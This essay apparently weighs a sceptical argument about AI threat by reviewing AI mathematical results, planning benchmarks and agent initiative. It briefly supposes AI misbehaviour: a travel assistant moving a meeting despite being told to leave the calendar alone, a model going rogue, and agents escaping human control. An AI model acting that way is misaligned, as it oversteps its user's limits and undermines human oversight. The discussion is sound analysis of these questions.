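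Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed δ > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. An unreleased OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed this limit for some fixed δ > 0 and arbitrarily large n.

Erdős had posed the problem, and specialists had worked on it for 80 years. OpenAI's staff gave it to the model during an evaluation. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who saw the result early, had tried and failed to disprove the conjecture. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that a colleague of his credited AI with "original ingenious ideas". The Fields medallist Tim Gowers called the solution a milestone in AI mathematics. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself, not just as a sign of what might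 come later.

OpenAI collected and published such reactions itself, so they may not be typical. But nine outside mathematicians, including Gowers, verified the construction and wrote it up, and Will Sawin of Princeton then improved it, according to The Indian Express' *When machines do math*.

Other people's use of the idea is better evidence of its originality than praise. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five papers that followed from the idea. One of them is about sums and products. The numbers from 1 to 10 give 19 different sums when added in pairs and 42 different products when multiplied in pairs. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that for any large set of n numbers, at least one of these two counts must be close to n². Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov argue in their paper that the conjecture is false for real numbers.

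*Ten advances*, from August 2026, also announced ten results by a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released the following month. No one had made progress on the main question in any of the ten problems for at least a decade. OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), a software developer, noted that the company had not disclosed how many problems it had tried without success.

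### The Jacobian conjecture

In mid-2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. Alpöge credited Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 as his collaborator.

The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to move points. One such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another polynomial map undoes it by sending (u, v) to (u − v², v). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches the area around each point, and for the first map it equals 1 everywhere. Keller conjectured that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes it.

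Checking a counterexample is much easier than checking a long proof. Anyone with algebra software can calculate the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place, which would mean it has no inverse. The Indian Express reports Alpöge's announcement but no independent check, so this case deserves less weight than the unit distance result.

### A fluid that speeds up without limit

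The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which they call a blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that a system of AI agents had found a blowup. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a large human role in directing the work. OpenAI's staff began the project after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium problems. They gave separate groups of agents different versions of the question, so some tried to prove that fluids stay smooth and others the opposite. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without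 friction, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches and passed the most useful findings between them. A group of about 10,000 agents reached a proof after 88 hours, and Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean.

People had also developed the approach. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces it to the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite sequence of smooth flows into one that blows up. Their fluid needs an outside force. The force on each layer is smooth, but the combined force can be rough, and the official problem allows only a smooth force.

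The agents found a construction that meets this condition, a shrinking vortex in which very large terms in the equations nearly cancel and leave a smooth force. They used a strategy invented by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who had not managed this step themselves. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

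There is also a dispute about whether the agents had more help. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related equations with Alpöge, questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on their unpublished work. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's proof uses a method similar to theirs and that OpenAI denied any influence. The company at first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had shown that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system. The dispute matters for judging originality as well as credit, because a model shows less originality when it uses a key idea it has already seen.

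The result looks correct, but a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in OpenAI's paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but it will not consider a solution for the prize until at least two years after publication. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a stronger result, a blowup with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that they had not yet released a data file that others need to check the result.

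### Counting the October release

On 6 October OpenAI published a large collection of results from an unreleased model. News reports gave several different totals, mostly because they were counting different things:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 | Problems that OpenAI gave the model |
| 722 | Manuscripts published on 6 October |
| 372 | Families of related results, which some reports call problems |
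| 719 | Manuscripts left after OpenAI withdrew three |
| 300 | Main results with a Lean version, about 42 percent of the 719 |

The first figure comes from IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and The Indian Express gives the other four. Reports of "more than 350" findings probably refer to the families. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports 706 results in total, which matches none of these figures.

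The published figures don't show what share of the problems the model solved. Dividing 722 by 4,000 gives 18 percent, but several manuscripts can belong to one family, and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has asked the company to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts a day after the release. One had a sign error, and the other two depended on it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised fourteen others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a specialist in number theory and Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

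Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious. Even correct results may be hard to use. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found one of his favourite problems in the collection and could not understand the paper about it.

Some mathematicians also doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of certain questions in the collection, because the questions were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model found its own problems, which Runco considers a mark of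 human creators. But it may have done so only because someone told it to.

The most admired result concerns the Riemann zeta function, a formula whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros that matter are complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that their real part is always exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that the real part never exceeds 7/8.

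The real parts of the zeros limit how far the number of primes below x can be from the standard estimate. Ignoring factors that grow more slowly, the error is at most about x^(7/8) if no real part exceeds 7/8, and about x^(1/2) if the hypothesis is true. For the roughly 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, the first limit allows an error of around 10²¹, and the second only around 10¹². Before this result, nobody had ruled out real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

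Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a person who had done this would receive "an instant Fields Medal" (Roberts, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*).

### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later, a claimed proof of the full hypothesis overshadowed that result. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he had found the proof while working with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a conventional paper.

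The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler, related problem. To prove a limit on how many solutions an equation could have, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that was zero many times over at every solution. For example, (x − 3)² is zero twice over at x = 3. A nonzero polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero 20 times over at every solution, there are at most 50 solutions.

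Differentiating a polynomial makes its repeated zeros easy to detect, but nobody can differentiate a whole number, so Alpöge and Claude needed a substitute. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge says that he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and that he guided the work to the right analogous problem. Examining the simpler setting led them to chains of theta lifts, operations that carry certain highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another. Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

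Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and he made the announcement a day after its stock-market debut, which is a reason for caution about his account of who contributed what. He says the cynical explanation of the timing is false.

His interests matter less to whether the proof is correct, because outsiders have checked it. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Lean's checker and four independently written kernels accepted the proof, although some further checks were still running on 22 November. Volunteers also confirmed that the code states the real hypothesis and not an easier one. The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

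Nobody can yet explain the whole argument, and Alpöge admits that he has not mastered large parts of it. A written version that he drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that by the end of November one team had reduced the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. A shorter proof should make it easier to see which ideas the argument depends on.

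The proof also weakens the common objection that AI companies report whichever problems their models happen to solve and call them important afterwards, because mathematicians had considered this problem important for more than a century. The proof surprised forecasters too. Understanding AI reports that a group of forecasters with strong records had given a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, and that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

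### Whether solving problems is the point

Some mathematicians regard these results as original work of the highest rank. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the October release began "a new era". Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the Riemann proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37, and thinks people will remember it as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them.

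Others object to measuring progress by solved problems. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, Tao said that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that optimising blindly for it is "now actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore but are not where they want to go. In his view, failed attempts and partial progress can teach mathematicians more than the final solution, so reaching it too quickly may prevent them from discovering other ideas. More than two dozen Fields medallists also warned in an open letter that the industry's rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

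These two positions are compatible. Kontorovich was judging an achievement, while Tao was talking about what mathematicians need from their work. A proof can be highly original and still teach people little until someone explains it. Tao is probably right that large numbers of unread proofs are bad for mathematics, but that doesn't support premise 2, because a system can solve a problem without advancing anyone's understanding of it.

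One version of Tao's concern does bear on originality. If nobody understands a proof, nobody can tell whether it contains a deep new idea or a vast number of routine steps. This is currently true of the Riemann proof and much of the October release.

### New results and new concepts

Boden's three kinds of creativity are joining familiar ideas, exploring a set of rules and changing the rules. What specialists have reported so far suggests the following classification:

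| Result | Kind of creativity | New concept? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and the ten Erdős problems | None, because the solutions were already in print | No |
| Aristotle's Erdős problem | Exploratory | None reported |
| Unit distances | Exploratory | A new construction using existing concepts |
| Jacobian conjecture, if correct | Exploratory | None reported |
| Navier–Stokes | Exploratory, extending a human strategy | None reported |
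| October release | Varies | Too early to say |
| Riemann hypothesis | Combinational at least | Possibly |

The Riemann proof is the hardest to classify. In March 2026 Tao said that mathematicians valued such problems partly because a solution would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. Making such a connection is combinational creativity, and Alpöge's description of the proof fits this well, since the proof applies an idea about polynomials to a distant part of number theory. If the chain of theta lifts turns out to be a useful concept in its own right, mathematicians may later describe it as a change in the rules. Understanding AI reports that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell.

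None of the other results clearly introduced a new concept, which is consistent with Franceschelli and Musolesi's view that agents are better at exploring than at transforming. A sceptic can also keep the loose version of premise 1, because nearly everything here joins or extends ideas that people already had. But on that version, recombination includes disproving a conjecture that had stood for 80 years and completing a strategy that its inventors could not, and premise 2 holds only if recombination is much weaker than that.

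Another result helps show where the limit might be. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound, the first half of another Millennium problem. A committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the proof on 10 November, after checking that the Lean version matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s.

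The second half is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten thinks there are no similar techniques for a model to build on here, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If a model solves it soon, and Witten is right about the lack of techniques, it will be much harder to call the result an extension of human work.

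## How well current systems plan in unfamiliar situations

Proving a theorem is a kind of planning, since the prover chooses steps that lead to a goal. But premise 2 is about plans of action, and researchers have tested more directly whether a model works out such plans or recalls them.

### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that language models rely on a form of recall he calls "universal approximate retrieval". A database returns a stored record exactly, whereas a language model rebuilds a likely text word by word and mixes its sources, so the result can be new without any reasoning behind it. Kambhampati compares this to the interview question "Why are manhole covers round?", which may have tested reasoning when it was first asked but now mostly tests whether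 the candidate has practised interview questions.

Kambhampati distinguishes knowledge about planning from a plan that someone can carry out. A model can list what a wedding needs, but a workable plan must also keep the steps from interfering with each other. For example, the deposit on the hall must not use up the money for the food. He thinks people often mistake the list for a plan because they never try to carry it out.

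In a footnote, he jokes that if GPT-4 goes rogue, people can stop it with a simple planning problem. This is roughly the argument from premise 2 to the conclusion, and the joke was fair for GPT-4.

### The same puzzle in different words

Kambhampati's group tested for recall by disguising the blocks puzzle. They kept its logic and changed the names of its actions and facts. In one version, described in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), "pick up" becomes "attack" and "A is on B" becomes "A craves B". The solution to the three-block puzzle then looks like this, with each move split into lifting a block and setting it down:

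| Ordinary wording | Disguised wording |
|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| Put down C | Succumb C |
| Pick up B | Attack B |
| Stack B on C | Overcome B from C |
| Pick up A | Attack A |
| Stack A on B | Overcome A from B |

The prompt states all the rules in the new words, so a system that works from the rules, such as a classical planner (a search program in the tradition of STRIPS), does equally well on both versions. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), the new names are either misleading words, as here, or random strings. GPT-3 solved none of 600 puzzles with misleading words and one of 600 with random strings.

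Later models improved on the ordinary puzzles long before they improved on the disguised ones. These are the best scores from *PlanBench* (2022), the group's collection of planning tests, and from Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*:

| Model | Ordinary words | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 4% | no figure |
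| o1-preview | 98% | 53% | 37% |

The first two rows fit Kambhampati's view well. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a translation back into ordinary words, it still solved only 10 percent of the disguised puzzles. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* reports an even clearer case, in which a model trained on planning problems solved no disguised puzzles. It tended to write the original block actions instead of following the new rules.

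OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was an early reasoning model, which is a language model that developers train by reward to write out long reasoning before it answers. It lost nearly half its score when words such as "attack" and "feast" replaced the original ones, so the original words clearly helped. But they cannot explain the 53 percent of problems it still solved, because the replacements point away from the solution. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found a similar drop on delivery problems, from 94 to 52 percent.

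The model was still unreliable. It solved about 24 percent of ordinary puzzles that needed at least 20 steps. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave it 100 puzzles with impossible goals. It recognised 27 of them as impossible and wrote out a full plan for 54.

### What a disguise leaves in place

Renaming a puzzle's actions removes the familiar wording but keeps the structure, which a model may also recognise. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) tested an open reasoning model, QwQ-32B, on 15 renamed versions of the same puzzles. Its accuracy ranged from 5 to 47 percent and was lowest when the new words formed another coherent story, such as planting and harvesting.

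When one disguise replaced the names with random strings, the model recognized the puzzle as Blocksworld, the researchers' name for the blocks puzzle, and translated it back. It used about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for other disguises. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that some disguised puzzles had entered its training data. They didn't see the model recognize the puzzle under the other names, so those scores are better evidence that it was working out solutions.

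### Language models against classical planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models with classical planners on problems much harder than a five-block puzzle, some with hundreds of blocks. The study used 360 newly generated tasks in eight settings from an international planning competition, including lifts, delivery lorries and planetary rovers. Each language model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task on one processor core.

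| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, a planner that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. It solved almost as many when every name in the tasks was meaningless.

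Again, the model recognized some of the disguised settings, regularly identifying four of the eight in its written reasoning from their structure alone. Recognition doesn't seem to explain its success, though, because the disguise lowered its score only slightly in the four settings it never identified, from 141 tasks solved to 134. The drop was also seven in the settings it did identify, from 104 to 97.

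*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the best models have nearly caught up with classical planners, but argues that they rely on knowledge of the world rather than symbolic search, because they solve fewer tasks when the tasks are disguised. This is plausible for DeepSeek-R1, which solved 41 percent fewer, but less so for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 6 percent fewer.

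A long plan isn't necessarily original. GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for a lift, but such plans mostly repeat the same few actions for each passenger. In the blocks tasks, Gemini often put every block on the table and built the towers from there, which is a well-known method. It may have recalled this method and worked out only how to apply it, as people often do.

Classical planners also keep some advantages. Scorpion Maidu solved 31 of the 45 rover tasks, while Gemini solved 16. Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners remain far ahead at finding the shortest plans, which their tests did not require. The language models also used vastly more computing power.

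Smaller models give less reason for confidence. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on planning solved no problems in two settings left out of its training. Most of its individual actions were legal, but it went in circles or wandered.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, may have found the reason. They tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on eight kinds of planning question, and the results fitted two separate abilities:

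- One is judging single actions, such as whether an action is possible now and what it would change. It improved with larger models and longer reasoning.
- The other is judging the problem as a whole, such as whether a state is reachable at all, or what must be true at some point in every plan. (In the three-block puzzle, every plan has to pass through a state with nothing on top of A.) It hardly improved.

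In their model, the chance of a correct answer is the chance of success with one ability multiplied by the chance of success with the other. If an AI system has a 90 percent chance on the first and a 30 percent chance on the second, it answers correctly only 27 percent of the time, however good it is with single actions. This would also explain why o1-preview wrote plans for impossible goals. Nobody has shown that the same weakness persists in the largest AI models.

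### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known case against reasoning models came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
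- **Checker Jumping:** swap two rows of checkers along a line with one empty space.
- **River Crossing:** ferry actors and their agents across a river without leaving any actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks.

On every puzzle, accuracy fell as the puzzle got larger and eventually dropped to around zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) but began to fail at eight (255 moves). Near the size where accuracy dropped to around zero, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. The models failed at about the same size even when the prompt included the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping.

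Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days, in a comment that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. According to Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, Lawsen later said he meant it as obvious satire. One of its objections was still correct, because some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles had no solution and so no model could have passed them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that n pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. A boat for three can therefore get at most five pairs across, and Apple had tested six or more.

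Lawsen's second objection was that the models reached their token limit. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so 13 disks need some 82,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. But eight disks need only about 2,550, and Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapsed well before the limit. He suggests that models stop early when the full answer would be long. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move with eight disks usually came around move 40, which looks more like an error than an early stop.

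Occasional mistakes could explain part of this. A model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time completes 255 moves in a row only 8 percent of the time. But it would complete 11 moves about 90 percent of the time, so such mistakes are a less likely explanation for Claude's failure on the River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

Models can make a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but fail River Crossing puzzles that need fewer moves. This result is the most relevant to whether models rely on recall. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them. Lawsen's explanation is that each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule and requires no search. Both explanations may be true.

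The Apple researchers have since dropped the unsolvable puzzles and the towers of more than 12 disks, but they stand by their conclusions. Those conclusions still describe the models of early 2025 reasonably well. The claim of a fundamental barrier now looks much weaker, because Corrêa and colleagues found newer models writing valid plans of more than 200 steps without tools.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve the 15-disk tower, and they nearly always succeeded, although he ran few trials. The collapse would therefore do little to hamper an agent, which can write a program and run it. The result isn't evidence that the models can plan, because the program is a standard exercise that was probably in their training data.

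### Signs of planning inside a model

Test scores can't settle whether a model looks ahead, so some researchers have examined the network itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. It wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

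Researchers found internal activity corresponding to the word "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. They then changed this activity to test whether it had any effect. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. So the model had picked the last word in advance and written the line to end with it.

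This refutes the idea that a program trained to predict the next word cannot look beyond it. But it is very little planning. The goal was one word, less than a line away, and the training data contained many rhymes.

*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) measures how many steps models can plan without writing any of them down. GPT-5.4 managed seven, but every model failed as the number grew. Longer plans therefore seem to depend on writing the steps down.

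Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn against reading that reasoning as a record of the model's thoughts. Training usually rewards the final answer and not the steps before it, so the steps need not be a valid argument for the answer. In their view, reward training compiles an outside checker's verdicts into the model. They mention a saying attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence consists of moving the "test" part of generate-and-test into the generator. If Minsky was right, reward training as they describe it would give the model some intelligence, which is more credit than they seem to intend.

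Kharlapenko and colleagues examined QwQ-32B's internal activity instead of relying on the steps it wrote. As the model worked on a disguised puzzle, its internal representation of "attack" shifted from the word's ordinary meaning towards the action's role in the puzzle. Different disguises of the same action ended up with similar representations. When the researchers inserted these later representations at an early stage of new puzzles, accuracy rose from 33 percent to as much as 43 percent. This suggests that the model does more than retrieve stored plans, since the representations would do little to help retrieval alone.

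The version of the model without reasoning training adapted in nearly the same way when it processed the same text. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that reward training mostly brings out abilities a model already has.

### Games without instructions

The prompts for all of these puzzles state the rules and the goal. ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games released by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, provides neither. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. It has to experiment to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists four abilities that the games require: exploring, building a model of how the game works, identifying a goal, and planning how to reach it.

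*Schema* (2026) gives the scoring formula. On each level, a player's credit is

(human actions / player's actions)²

up to a maximum of 1.15, and unfinished levels earn nothing. The human figure comes from people playing for the first time, as *VISTA* (2026) explains. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. In a game with three levels, a player that finishes the first two at human speed and then gets stuck scores 3/6, or 50 percent. One that finishes all three but needs ten times as many actions as a person scores 1 percent.

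A very low score can therefore mean that a system fails or that it finishes by trial and error, and in either case it hasn't planned efficiently. People can solve all the games, while the best AI score around the time of the benchmark's release was 0.50 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July. On 3 September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7 percent.

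That figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the model each screen, sends back its actions and controls how much of the earlier turns it can still see. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent on a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in view. The like-for-like comparison is between March's 0.50 and 62.7, because part of the improvement from 0.50 to 99.9 came from the software around the model. The higher figure still matters to someone worried about threats, since people can use an agent without the standard harness.

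These scores come from games whose files are not public, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the solutions. It may have trained on the 25 public games or similar ones, which could teach it how such games tend to work, but it would still have to discover the rules of each new game.

It is less clear how much of the difficulty lies in planning. *DiG-bench* (2026) uses its own games to compare play with and without the rules. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had the rules, it failed at only one game, so its other failures came from not discovering the rules. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception rather than planning. If so, some of the rise to 62.7 percent may come from better perception of the screen.

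This division matters less for premise 2 than it does for researchers. A system that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game and then wins has produced a plan that nobody gave it, although the goal it discovered was chosen by the game's designers.

### Long tasks

A serious plot might take weeks, whereas games last minutes. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50 percent time horizon. A two-hour horizon means that the tasks take a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes.

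METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes, although a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

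The horizon also measures a task's length, not its novelty, and a model can manage longer tasks just by making fewer mistakes. If a task consists of familiar half-hour steps and one failure ruins it, raising the success rate on each step from 95.8 to 97.9 percent doubles the horizon from eight hours to 16. Real tasks are messier, and a model can recover from mistakes it detects, but some of the growth in horizons probably comes from greater reliability.

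Reliability still helps anyone carrying out a long plan. But METR's tasks mostly leave out people who resist the plan and may force the planner to start again from a worse position.

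## Whether current systems act on their own initiative

In almost all the planning tests, people told the system what to achieve, and even in ARC-AGI-3 the games' designers chose the goal. A sceptic can therefore accept that AI systems produce new plans and still defend premise 3, the claim that a system cannot set its own goals if it only derives or recombines.

### Four kinds of initiative

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to book her a trip to a conference in Lisbon, and gives it access to her email, calendar and bank card. People might say that the assistant showed initiative if it did any of these things:

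| Kind of initiative | Example | Who set the end | Who chose the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a final goal | It drops the booking and starts a campaign against air travel | The assistant | The assistant |
| Choosing a problem to work on | She asks it only to make her work travel easier, and it decides to tackle her habit of booking late | She did, in outline | The assistant |
| Adopting a subgoal | It finds that her passport has expired and sets out to get it renewed | She did | The assistant |
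| Taking an unrequested step | It moves a meeting in her calendar so that she can catch a cheaper flight | She did | The assistant |

A subgoal is something the assistant tries to achieve, while a step is an action it takes. The assistant could adopt the subgoal of renewing the user's passport and still ask before sending any forms. It could also take an unrequested step without adopting a new subgoal, for example by paying for a better seat.

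Nobody spells out every step of a request. A user who asks an AI assistant for a flight expects it to look at timetables, but she may or may not mind if it moves a meeting. Moving the meeting is much stronger evidence of initiative if she has told the assistant to leave her calendar alone, because then the step can't have been part of her request.

One way to tell a subgoal from a final goal is to remove the goal it serves. Suppose an AI assistant is renewing a user's passport for a trip, and she cancels the trip. If the assistant stops, the renewal was only a subgoal. If it continues, the renewal may have become a final goal, although the assistant may instead have inferred that she will need a passport for her next trip.

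Whether a system is choosing a problem or a final goal depends on how much the instruction leaves open. "Make my work travel easier" leaves the system some choice, while "do something useful today" leaves it nearly all of the choice.

### The case that initiative is missing

The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes Deutsch as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", rather than mechanically turning prompts into output. He therefore doubts that anyone can test for general intelligence as they would test a piece of software. He thinks we know that people have it from their histories, including how they came to care about the problems they work on.

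Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a test to Deutsch. Suppose a future model called GPT-8 solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics, and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch said this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.

The test combines solving quantum gravity with choosing to work on it. A solution would show enormous ability, but a model could produce one because someone told it to. Only the choice of problem is evidence of initiative, and choosing a much easier problem would be equally good evidence.

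A model's explanation of why it worked on a problem would not be enough to show that it chose the problem itself, because a language model can write a plausible reason for working on almost anything, including a problem that a person assigned to it. A record of its instructions would be better evidence. Outsiders have no such record for the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, so they can't tell whether the model posed some of the questions itself.

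Deutsch's view also raises the question of whether people choose their own motives. A lawyer may retrain as a nurse because she wants to be useful, and she may have learned to want that from her parents. If people choose each motive on the basis of another one, they can't have chosen all of them. Deutsch could reply that people can still criticise any of their motives, one at a time, just as scientists can criticise any theory. People and machines would then differ in how far they can revise their goals.

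*On the Creativity of AI Agents* has a more specific list of what current agents lack. The paper by Franceschelli and Musolesi names three traits:

- **Intrinsic motivation** is an interest in the task for its own sake. Agents work only on external inputs, whereas people tend to be more creative when they solve problems they discovered themselves.
- **Continual learning** means that experience changes the learner. An agent can save notes or a new tool, but the same unchanged model reads them the next time.
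- **Intentionality** is the capacity to act on purpose, which Franceschelli and Musolesi link to consciousness. They say that an agent can decide on its next action but cannot refuse to produce a response.

This is a fair description of most current agents, and good evidence that they don't choose final goals. It has less bearing on the other kinds of initiative. The travel assistant can work out that an expired passport is a problem without enjoying travel or being conscious. Its inability to learn from experience would matter more in a project lasting months, though good notes can partly make up for that.

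Franceschelli and Musolesi doubt all three traits would be welcome. A task that an agent enjoys might be useless to the people it works for, and they warn that real intrinsic motivation could allow agents to escape human control.

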